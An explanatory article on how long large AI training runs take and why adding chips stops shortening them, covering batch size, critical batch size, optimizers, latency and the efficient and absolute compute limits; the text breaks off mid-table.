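# Training longer or on more chips: how long an AI training run should last when adding chips stops helping

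## What determines how long a training run takes

A training run is the continuous process that produces one AI model's weights from data. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the model that determine how it responds to an input, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. They start out random, and the run adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, do the arithmetic.

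A developer can make a training run larger by using more chips or running them for longer, and developers have done both. In 2017, training the original Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took 8 GPUs and 12 hours, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks what goes into AI systems. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, took about 16,000 GPUs and, by Epoch AI's count, 72 days, which is about 2,000 times as many chips and 144 times as long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in leading language models' training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

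How much adding chips shortens a training run depends on how much of the work can be done at the same time.

### Steps in sequence, work in parallel

A training run is a series of gradient steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, breaks each step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors to calculate the gradient, which shows, for each weight, which way a small change would reduce the error and by how much. The update then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step starts with a new batch.

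Training steps must run one after another because each step changes the weights, and the next gradient has to be computed from the new weights. Step 1,001 can't begin until step 1,000 has finished, no matter how many chips are available.

Chips can share much of the work within a training step. All the tokens in a batch pass through the same weights, so different chips can process different tokens at the same time and combine their gradients at the end. But a language model is a stack of layers, and layer 50 can't start on a token until layer 49 has finished with it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) treats the sequence of steps and the sequence of layers as the two serial parts of training. Chips can divide up the batch, the width of each layer and, in some models, a set of separate sub-networks called experts.

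The size of the batch therefore decides how long the queue of steps is:

number of steps = training tokens ÷ batch size

Hugging Face puts recent batch sizes at roughly 4 to 60 million tokens and gives an example from each end. Llama 1, an early Meta model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text in batches of about 4 million, which works out to 350,000 steps. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on ten times as much text, 14 trillion tokens, but used batches of about 60 million and so needed a third fewer steps, some 233,000.

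### How compute turns into days

Two formulas are enough to estimate the length of a run, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out both in a report on measuring training compute. One counts what the hardware delivers:

compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Compute here is the number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An H100 peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about double that with 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that peak that the run achieves. The Joint Research Centre gives 20% to 60% as typical, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. The usual measure of utilization counts only the operations that training strictly needs, so it excludes the repeated work when developers discard intermediate results and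 recalculate them, as they often do to save memory. Time means wall-clock time, not chip-hours summed over the whole cluster.

The other formula counts what the model requires:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training uses per weight per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book How To Scale Your Model, derives it from the matrix multiplications. The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4 more because it does two calculations of that size, one for the gradient of the weight and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes through only a few of the experts, so only the parameters that the token uses count.

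The formula ignores attention, the part of a Transformer that compares tokens with one another, which adds little computation unless the texts are very long. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Joint Research Centre compared the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The 6% error is too small to matter here.

Now take a model with 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text. It needs 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization delivers 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or 139 days. (In chip-hours it's 333 million.)

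The same calculation is roughly accurate for a real run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a speed of about 400 trillion FLOP per second on each of 16,384 H100s. At that speed, the run would take 67 days, compared with the 72 days Epoch AI reports. Meta ran part of the training on fewer chips and had hundreds of interruptions, so a gap of a few days is to be expected.

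The example's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. To find the balance that gives the lowest loss, meaning the smallest error in predicting text, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and projected that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 21.2 trillion tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, an existing model four times its size. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task they tried.

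The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is good enough for estimates, but too rough to predict a run's length to the nearest week. When Meta fitted a curve to its own data, the best split for the Llama 3 budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adds that the curve gets flatter around its minimum as budgets grow, so a split slightly off the best one performs almost as well.

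The rule also has a consequence for time. If tokens are always 20 times parameters, compute is 120 × parameters², so a model twice as large needs four times the compute. It also needs twice as many steps, unless the batch grows too:

number of steps = 20 × parameters ÷ batch size

The 2-trillion-parameter model needs 2.5 million steps with batches of 16 million tokens, the size Meta used. If the run lasts 139 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds.

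### Dividing a step among chips

Developers have four ways to spread this work:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch, and the copies combine their gradients once per step.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the weight matrices inside a layer, so that several chips work on the same layer together and exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications.
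- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results down the line in small portions of the batch so that fewer chips sit idle.
- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the ones that will process it.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list is complete. Chips can split a single matrix multiplication only along the batch or along the weights. Any other division gives different multiplications to different chips, either at different depths of the model or side by side at the same depth. Meta also used "context parallelism" for very long texts, which gives different stretches of one text to different chips. But *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, treats that as a kind of data parallelism, which seems right.

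A training run can combine these methods, and multiplying their degrees gives the number of chips. For most of its work at full scale, Meta used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, which takes 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips.

### When more chips stop helping, and when more time does

The compute formula puts no limit on the number of chips. With 10 million H100s at 40% utilization, it gives a training time of 33 hours for the 139-day run. But utilization would fall far below 40% with that many chips. To finish in 33 hours, the run would have to complete each of its 2.5 million steps in about a twentieth of a second, and a batch of 16 million tokens would leave each chip with an average of 1.6 tokens per step.

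Meta's figures show a mild form of this. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each chip had half as many tokens to work on per step, and utilization slipped from 43% to 41%. Speed per chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second, so doubling the chips made the run about 1.86 times as fast. That is close to the ideal of twice as fast, but the gain from each doubling will shrink if the number of chips keeps doubling.

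Batch size is one limit on how much adding chips can shorten a training run. A larger batch lets more chips work in parallel, but beyond the critical batch size the extra tokens hardly improve the gradient estimate, so the run needs almost as many steps as before and uses far more compute.

Communication between chips also affects how long a training run takes. Chips have to exchange results within every step, and each exchange has some latency, a minimum delay that extra chips and bandwidth can't remove. The volume of traffic can slow training well before latency becomes the main limit. Developers normally have chips communicate while they calculate, so that communication doesn't add time, but How To Scale Your Model explains that adding chips increases the traffic and leaves each chip less calculation to overlap with it.

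Batch size and communication between chips together set a parallelism ceiling, the number of chips beyond which adding more no longer shortens a given run, or shortens it only with a steep loss of utilization. A developer at this ceiling who wants to put more compute into the run has to train for longer.

Running longer has no comparable technical limit. Epoch AI sees no fundamental barrier to extending a run if the model fits in the cluster's memory, only engineering problems such as failing chips. But Epoch AI's *The longest training run* argues that a run can last so long that one started later, with better hardware and algorithms, beats it.

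Computing capacity and algorithms both improve quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, as of November 2026, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center doubles every seven months. Algorithmic progress is harder to see from outside. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes it as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, through better algorithms, data or training techniques. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates of its speed: the compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, falls by around 3× a year, or, in a guess from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, falls by about 4× a year. These estimates are close enough that 3× a year is a reasonable working figure.

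Effective compute puts the two kinds of gain on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If efficiency triples in a year, 10^26 FLOP spent next year is worth 3 × 10^26 FLOP spent with today's methods. (Some writers, Epoch AI among them, use the phrase more loosely, for anything that stretches a compute budget, including cheaper hardware and more money.)

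At 3× a year, algorithms become about 1.5 times as efficient during the 139-day run. A competitor who starts on the day it ends, and trains on the same chips for the same length of time, gets 1.5 times the effective compute, and more if the chips are newer. If both runs lasted two years, the factor would be nine. A developer with a deadline therefore has to choose a starting date as well as a cluster, because starting later means better methods and hardware throughout the run but fewer days of computing.

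Most developers run out of chips before adding more would stop helping. An actor who gathered the chips of many owners in one place would have more than a training run can use, and would need to work out how long the run should last and how soon the model would be ready.

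## How many chips it takes to save time by enlarging the batch

A developer with spare chips can use them to enlarge the batch. If each chip still processes the same number of tokens per step, a step takes about as long as before, and ten times the chips process ten times the tokens per step. (Latency eventually limits this, but we can set it aside for now.) The run would finish ten times sooner if the model also learned ten times as much from each step. It very nearly does when batches are small but falls short when they are large, and the shortfall determines how many extra chips it takes to save a given amount of time.

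### The trade of compute for time

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put a formula to this. Suppose a model has to reach a certain level of performance. S is the number of steps it takes to get there, and E is the number of examples it processes on the way, which for a language model means tokens. Then:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach the target, using an enormous batch. E_min is the smallest number of examples that could reach it, using a tiny batch. No run can have both, and the ratio between them is the critical batch size:

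critical batch size = E_min ÷ S_min

Since E is just the batch size B times S, the formula comes apart into two that are easier to use, with B_crit for the critical batch size:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

At the critical batch size both brackets equal 2, so the run needs twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data. Making the batch four times as large lowers the first bracket from 2 to 1.25 and raises the second from 2 to 5. The run then uses 4 times the chips and 2.5 times the compute, but its time falls only to 62.5%, so a ten-month run would still take six and a quarter months. The first bracket can't fall below 1 however large the batch gets, so no number of chips can bring the run under five months.

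| Batch (multiple of critical size) | Chips | Time | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |

The slope of the curve is the extra compute needed to shorten training by another month. At the critical batch size, this equals the compute the whole cluster does in a month. At k times the critical batch size, it is k² times as much. If 100,000 chips correspond to the critical batch size, saving another month takes about 100,000 extra chip-months at that size, 1.6 million at four times that size, and 4,000 at a fifth of it.

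For a developer with a given number of chips, the number of extra chips needed to save a month is inversely proportional to the critical batch size, so doubling the critical batch size halves the number needed.

### Gradient noise

The curve bends because gradients are noisy. A batch is a sample of the training text, so its gradient is an estimate of the gradient over the whole text. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise. Two small steps in a row then make about as much progress as one step with both batches combined, so doubling the batch saves nearly half the steps. With a very large batch, the estimate is close to exact. Another batch of the same size would give almost the same gradient, so adding it to the first changes the step very little.

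McCandlish and colleagues measure this with the gradient noise scale. In its simple form, it is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If each step has the best possible size, then:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale/B)

When the batch equals the noise scale, a step makes half the progress that a perfect gradient would allow, and the run needs twice the minimum number of steps. The critical batch size sits at the same point on the trade-off curve, so it should roughly equal the noise scale. On eight tasks, from recognizing images to playing the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within a factor of ten. The noise scale also rose during training as the loss fell.

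For language models, the noise scale is more useful as an explanation than as a measuring tool. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and the simple form also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. Most developers of language models use a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), usually Adam or its variant AdamW. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical batch size of two language models directly and found that the noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the noise scale only as an intuition for where the curve turns.

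### Longer training raises the critical batch size

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the critical batch size grows as the loss falls, so a model that has to reach a lower loss can use a larger batch efficiently. But developers usually lower the loss by enlarging the model and its training data together, so this rule didn't show which of the two affected the critical batch size.

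Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, pulled them apart. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. When they enlarged model and data together, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of model size. When they kept the data at about 3 billion tokens and enlarged only the model, the exponent fell to 0.087, so a model ten times as large could use a batch only about 22% larger. And when they kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data, the growth came back. Expressed in tokens, with D for the size of the training data, their law is roughly:

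critical batch size ≈ 17.75 × D^0.47

Quadrupling the data nearly doubles the critical batch size. Enlarging the model alone does almost nothing for it.

Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues did in 2018. They set it where a run needs 20% more data than it would with a small batch, rather than 100% more. On the 2018 curve, the 20% overhead occurs at a fifth of the critical batch size, so Zhang and colleagues' numbers need to be multiplied by about five before they go into the table above.

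For the 139-day run in the previous section, with 40 trillion tokens, 100,000 H100s and batches of 16 million tokens, the law gives a critical batch size of 44 million tokens at a 20% overhead, or about 220 million in the 2018 sense. Enlarging the batch from 16 to 44 million tokens would take 274,000 chips. The run would finish in 57 days and use 12% more compute. Each month saved would take about 20,000 extra chip-months, only a fifth of what the original cluster does in a month. But the experiments behind the law used tens of billions of tokens at most, so applying it to 40 trillion means extrapolating about a thousandfold.

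In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and got nearly the same exponent, 0.462, despite using different data, a different architecture and a different learning-rate schedule. They also found that the trade-off curve fitted well except at very small batches.

Many combinations of model size and data reach the same loss. If a developer saves time only by enlarging the batch, a small model trained on a lot of text has two advantages. The extra text raises the critical batch size, and having fewer parameters makes each step shorter. In Bergsma and colleagues' large-batch runs, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter beat models with 610 million parameters and the usual 20, on both compute and time. The team concludes that anyone who needs a very large batch should use more than 20 tokens per parameter.

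This depends on how the developer divides the model among chips. The comparison assumes that doubling the parameters doubles the time per step. If the developer could split the larger model so well that its steps took no longer, training time would depend only on the number of steps, and large models with little training data would be fastest. Real runs fall between these two cases, because the layers still have to run in order.

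### Where the 2018 formula breaks down

The most economical batch is larger than one example, although the formula, taken literally, implies that one is best. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of text, the loss was lowest, at 2.563, with 252 sequences per batch. It was slightly worse with 63 sequences, at 2.579, and much worse with 8,064, at 2.891.

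Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaces the usual scaling law with one that has separate terms for batch size and number of steps, so it can be used to calculate the best batch size. Fitted to one large collection of runs, the law gives a best batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model. For 40 trillion training tokens, that would be 33 million. Another law in Schaipp's comparison, from DeepSeek, gives 196 million, so neither extrapolation is very reliable. A finding that stays closer to the data is that a roughly fourfold range of batch sizes wastes at most 5% of compute. A developer at the bottom of that range can save a good deal of time by moving to the top, with little extra compute.

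Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, reject the formula for most current training because of a change in how developers schedule the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers used to lower it gradually over the whole run. Many now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the rate at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end. Under the formula, a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. Zhou and colleagues found that this was true early in the constant phase, but that below a certain loss the larger batch needed less data.

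Gradient noise explains the reversal too. With a constant learning rate, noise moves the weights as much late in the run as early on, while the remaining improvements get smaller. Below some batch size, the noise undoes each step's progress, and the loss stops falling however long the run lasts. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the critical batch size with a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches its target loss, and an optimal one, which reaches it with the least data. Both rise as the loss falls. The researchers fitted the new curve to models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, all at a single learning rate.

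The old formula mostly holds for someone trying to save time. On the large-batch side, the new curve has the same shape as the old one, with data use rising steeply as the number of steps approaches a minimum. The last months that can be cut from a run therefore still take as much extra compute as before. The curves differ below the optimal batch size, where enlarging the batch saves both time and compute.

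### Raising the batch during the run

If the useful batch grows as the loss falls, any fixed batch is too large at the start, too small at the end, or both. Batch-size warmup addresses this by starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training.

To find out when to enlarge the batch, Merrill and colleagues took checkpoints of the open models OLMo 1B and 7B and continued training from each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches. For both models, this batch size began near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens.

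They then trained OLMo 1B on 658 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling the batch size at 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. This took 43% fewer steps than keeping the batch at 1,024, and the final loss was slightly lower, 2.543 against 2.549. The model did slightly worse on benchmark questions than the one trained with 1,024 documents throughout, but better than one trained with 4,096 throughout. With only one run of each kind, differences this small don't mean much, so it's fair to read the results as showing no loss of quality.

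Both runs processed the same number of tokens, so finishing sooner took no extra compute. It does require more chips, because the final batch occupies four times as many as the first. A developer that reserves all of them from the start leaves three quarters idle for almost half the run. Unless it uses the idle chips for other work, it pays for about 2.3 times the chip-time of the small-batch run.

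Training with the fixed large batch took 75% fewer steps than with the small one, and the final loss, 2.551, was only 0.002 higher. A developer who cared mostly about when training finished might well accept the higher loss.

The levelling-off is harder to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' law, in which longer runs keep raising the critical batch size, and Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the two are compatible. If 17 million tokens were also the limit for longer runs, the 139-day run would already be at that limit, and saving another month would take far more than 20,000 chip-months. But several developers have recently used batches several times that size, which suggests that 17 million tokens is not the limit for longer runs.

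A ramp can also reduce the compute used by an already fast run without slowing it down. In experiments with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) finds that a run can start with a small batch, switch to a large one late, and reach the same loss in the same number of steps as a run with large batches throughout. It uses less compute because the early steps process fewer tokens. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), a ramp from 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens nearly matched a fixed batch of 7.8 million with about a quarter of the data.

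Savings look smaller when the comparison is with a well-chosen fixed batch. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) derives the best batch schedule mathematically and tests it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The schedule improves compute efficiency by 6% to 15%. According to the paper's formula, the batch should keep growing if the learning rate is constant, but a fixed batch is best if the learning rate falls linearly to zero. Enlarging the batch and lowering the learning rate both reduce the noise late in training, so a developer who does one gains less from the other.

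The number of steps saved by enlarging the batch also depends on the optimizer. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) reports a method that adjusts the batch size automatically. On a 160-million-parameter model, it cut the steps needed with Muon, a newer optimizer, by up to 67%. At 1 billion parameters, it cut steps by 32% and 12% with two simpler optimizers, but with AdamW it never reached the loss of the fixed-batch baseline.

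### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

AdamW adjusts the update for each weight separately. Muon and a similar optimizer, SOAP, treat each matrix of weights as a whole and account for how its entries change together. They need more calculation per step than AdamW, but they make better use of a large batch.

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, compares Muon with AdamW on training time and number of chips. It trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. For any given number of chips, Muon reached the target loss sooner. AdamW needed more tokens than Muon, and the gap grew with the batch, so Muon kept its advantage well beyond the critical batch size. Muon therefore reduces the number of extra chips needed to save a month at large batch sizes, where that number is highest.

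Those batches are small by current standards. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Nvidia with batches of up to 100 million tokens, models of up to 72 billion parameters and up to 3 trillion tokens of data. Muon and SOAP stayed stable and kept their efficiency at the largest batches, while AdamW got worse.

The largest of these were mixture-of-experts models, which have the advantage that each expert trains on only part of the batch, and smaller batches are generally easier to train with. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, an expert receives only about 3% of the batch, or some 3 million tokens out of 100 million. The parts of the model that every token passes through still process all 100 million, and Khona and colleagues think those parts are where the choice of optimizer matters.

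Some results favor the newer optimizers less clearly. In tests on small image-recognition models, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that Muon scaled better to large batches than AdamW but had a smaller critical batch size. Critical batch size there meant the batch size that needed the least total computation, which is closer to what Zhou and colleagues call the optimum. Changing a detail of an optimizer can also move the limit. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), AdamW's results got much worse at 4 million tokens per batch. A variant that needs no learning-rate schedule failed at 2 million, but it matched AdamW after a change to its momentum, the running average of past gradients.

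In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested full Gauss-Newton, an idealized method that uses far more information about the curvature of the loss than optimizers such as SOAP. With batches so large that enlarging them further saved no steps, it reached the target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP. So even S_min, the minimum number of steps, depends on the optimizer. But the models had at most 150 million parameters, and each of the 54 steps contained a series of smaller Muon steps that had to run one after another. The method therefore doesn't reduce training time yet, and Abreu and colleagues present it as a target for optimizers that need less computation.

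Developers have already used much of the room for larger batches. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-3 reached 3.2 million tokens per batch in 2020 and Llama 3 405B reached 16 million. Kimi K2, which used a form of Muon, had 67 million throughout, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro reached 94.4 million. *LIBRA* (2026) lists a ramp from 16 to 128 million for MiniMax-01. (Smaller batches work better when a run has to repeat its data.) With batches of 94.4 million tokens, the 40-trillion-token run would need about 424,000 steps instead of 2.5 million, and its shortest possible duration would depend on how short each step can be.

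## Calculating the shortest possible run

Larger batches reduce the number of gradient steps, but every step still takes some time, and extra chips can shorten it only so far. The 139-day run allows 4.8 seconds per step. With unlimited chips, a step of the same model could take a few thousandths of a second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this minimum step time to calculate the shortest possible run with any number of chips. They also calculate a longer duration, below which a run is still possible but wastes much of its hardware.

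### The least time a step can take

Like the layers of a model, the matrix multiplications inside a layer have to run in order when one needs the result of another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify the Transformer to two multiplications per layer. With n_layer for the number of layers, that makes a chain of 2 × n_layer multiplications in the forward pass and another 2 × n_layer in the backward pass. (The gradients of the weights can wait for idle moments, so calculating them doesn't lengthen the chain.)

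Dividing a multiplication among more chips speeds it up until latency takes over. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed smaller and smaller multiplications on an A100, the predecessor of the H100, and the time stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds, because starting and finishing each calculation has a fixed overhead. Chips that share a multiplication also have to combine their results, which costs a few more microseconds even on a fast network. They allow 9 microseconds for everything, called t_latency here. So:

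minimum time per step = 4 × n_layer × t_latency

With N for the number of parameters and B for the batch size, the run needs 20 × N ÷ B steps, as before. Multiplying the two gives the shortest possible run length, L:

minimum L = 80 × N × n_layer × t_latency ÷ B

If the 2-trillion-parameter model has 100 layers and trains on batches of 4 million tokens, the values Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume, each step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. The run has 10 million steps, so it lasts at least 36,000 seconds, or 10 hours.

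With batches of 94.4 million tokens, like DeepSeek-V4 Pro's, the shortest possible run would take 25 minutes, if the model needed no extra text. But doing 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 25 minutes would take over 300 million H100s at full speed, so a developer would run out of chips long before latency mattered.

Even with the smaller batch, 10 hours is probably an underestimate. Hoffmann and colleagues' models got deeper as they got larger. At the same rate, this model would have about 185 layers, and the minimum would be 18 hours. A real Transformer layer can also have four multiplications in sequence instead of two, which would raise the minimum further. Epoch AI points out that with common communication software, latency grows with the number of servers that have to combine results, although a different network layout could avoid this.

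Current training runs are far from this minimum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication took an A100 about a millisecond during the training of Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, which is over 200 times the 4.5 microseconds they measured.

### When extra chips start to go to waste

A developer who keeps adding chips runs into another problem much earlier: the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

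Each chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a block with three dimensions, two for its piece of the weight matrix and one for the number of tokens. The amount of arithmetic depends on the block's volume, and the amount of data the chip must fetch and exchange depends on its surface area. Halving all three dimensions cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. If the blocks keep shrinking, the network or the chip's memory eventually can't move data as fast as the chip can process it.

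For a standard server with eight H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the smallest efficient block at about 26,400 by 26,400 weights and 591 tokens. The number of such blocks in a run determines how many chips can work on it efficiently:

efficient number of chips ∝ B × N ÷ n_layer

A larger batch or a larger model provides more blocks. Extra layers give the pipeline more stages, but they make each layer narrower (for a given number of parameters) and require the developer to cut the batch into smaller portions to keep the stages busy. On balance, extra layers reduce the number of chips the run can use.

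For the 2-trillion-parameter model with 4-million-token batches, the formula gives about 390,000 H100s. At full rated speed, they would finish the run in about two weeks, which is 35 times the absolute minimum. At Meta's utilization of about 40%, they would take five weeks.

Adding chips beyond that number still shortens the run, but each added chip helps less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so halving the time takes 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips instead of twice as many. Once latency is the bottleneck, doubling the number of chips halves utilization, so the run gets no shorter.

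Both minimums are inversely proportional to the batch size. With Meta's batch size of 16 million tokens, the efficient minimum is three and a half days, on about 1.6 million H100s, and the absolute minimum is two and a half hours.

### Twice the time, four times the compute

The same formulas can give the largest run that fits into a given time. The absolute limit on model size is:

largest N = L × B ÷ (80 × n_layer × t_latency)

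For a three-month run, this comes to about 400 trillion parameters, and training such a model takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The efficient limit for the same duration is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times lower, which is enough to train a model with about 13 trillion parameters.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph checked the efficient limit with a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a run among chips. They defined the limit as the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, the simulation also gave 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

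Both limits grow with the square of the run length. A run that lasts twice as long has time for twice as many steps. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that allows a model with twice the parameters, which takes four times the compute. The larger model also has twice as many blocks to divide among chips, so it can keep twice as many chips busy, and running them for twice as long provides the fourfold compute.

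| Run length | Efficient limit (FLOP) | H100s at the efficient limit | Absolute limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10^28 | 2.5 million | 2 × 10^31 |
| 6 months | 8 × 10^28 | 5 million | 8 × 10^31 |
| 9 months | 1.8 × 10^29 | 7.5 million | 1.8 × 10^32 |
| 12 months | 3.2 × 10^29 | 10 million | 3.2 × 10^32 |

The table assumes 4-million-token batches, 100 layers and H100s running at full rated speed.

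For a model of fixed size, a developer can shorten training by adding chips, up to a limit. The 2-trillion-parameter model could train on 39,000 H100s for 20 weeks or on 390,000 for two weeks, with the same utilization. Using more than 390,000 chips efficiently requires a larger model, which takes longer to train. A longer deadline therefore lets a developer with a very large number of chips use more of them efficiently.

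Squaring also magnifies errors, so if the true latency is three times the assumed one, the absolute limit is nine times lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their closed-form estimates accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. The calculations leave out chip failures, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

The efficient limit is close. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could do about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months, just under the efficient limit for H100s. The absolute limit is much further away. Even 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices for H100s, so a developer would probably run out of money first.

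### Larger batches and shallower models

The limits depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to depth (B ÷ n_layer). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this ratio stays roughly constant as models get larger. They describe the evidence for this as weak, and the result changes enormously if the assumption is wrong.

The scaling law of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, lets batches grow faster than that. Using it, Epoch AI recalculated the efficient limit as about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. An earlier scaling law from DeepSeek lets the batch grow with roughly the cube root of compute. In the simulation, that moves the efficient limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call rather optimistic. The absolute limit would be as high as 3 × 10^36 FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year.

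If the batch grows faster than the depth, extra time also becomes more valuable. Under DeepSeek's law, the limits rise with about the 3.3rd power of run length, so doubling the run length allows about ten times the compute.

Today's batches are already much larger than 4 million tokens. Increasing the batch from 4 million to 94.4 million tokens would raise the efficient limit more than 500-fold for a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights. The limit is lower for mixture-of-experts models, because each expert processes only part of the batch. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a model that sends each token to one in 32 of its experts has a limit 32 times lower than a dense model at the same batch size. With a batch of 94.4 million tokens, its limit would be about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in three months, about 17 times the limit for a dense model with a batch of 4 million.

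Halving the number of layers while keeping the same number of parameters would quadruple the limits. Researchers know little about how much this would reduce performance. Epoch AI mentions experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only slight damage. This suggests that a model built with fewer layers from the start might do well, though nobody has shown this at scale. A developer could also train on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, which takes fewer steps but yields less capability per FLOP.

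### Faster connections between chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips, which in a standard H100 cluster reaches only the eight chips in a server. The efficient limits for three-month runs were:

| H100 cluster | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
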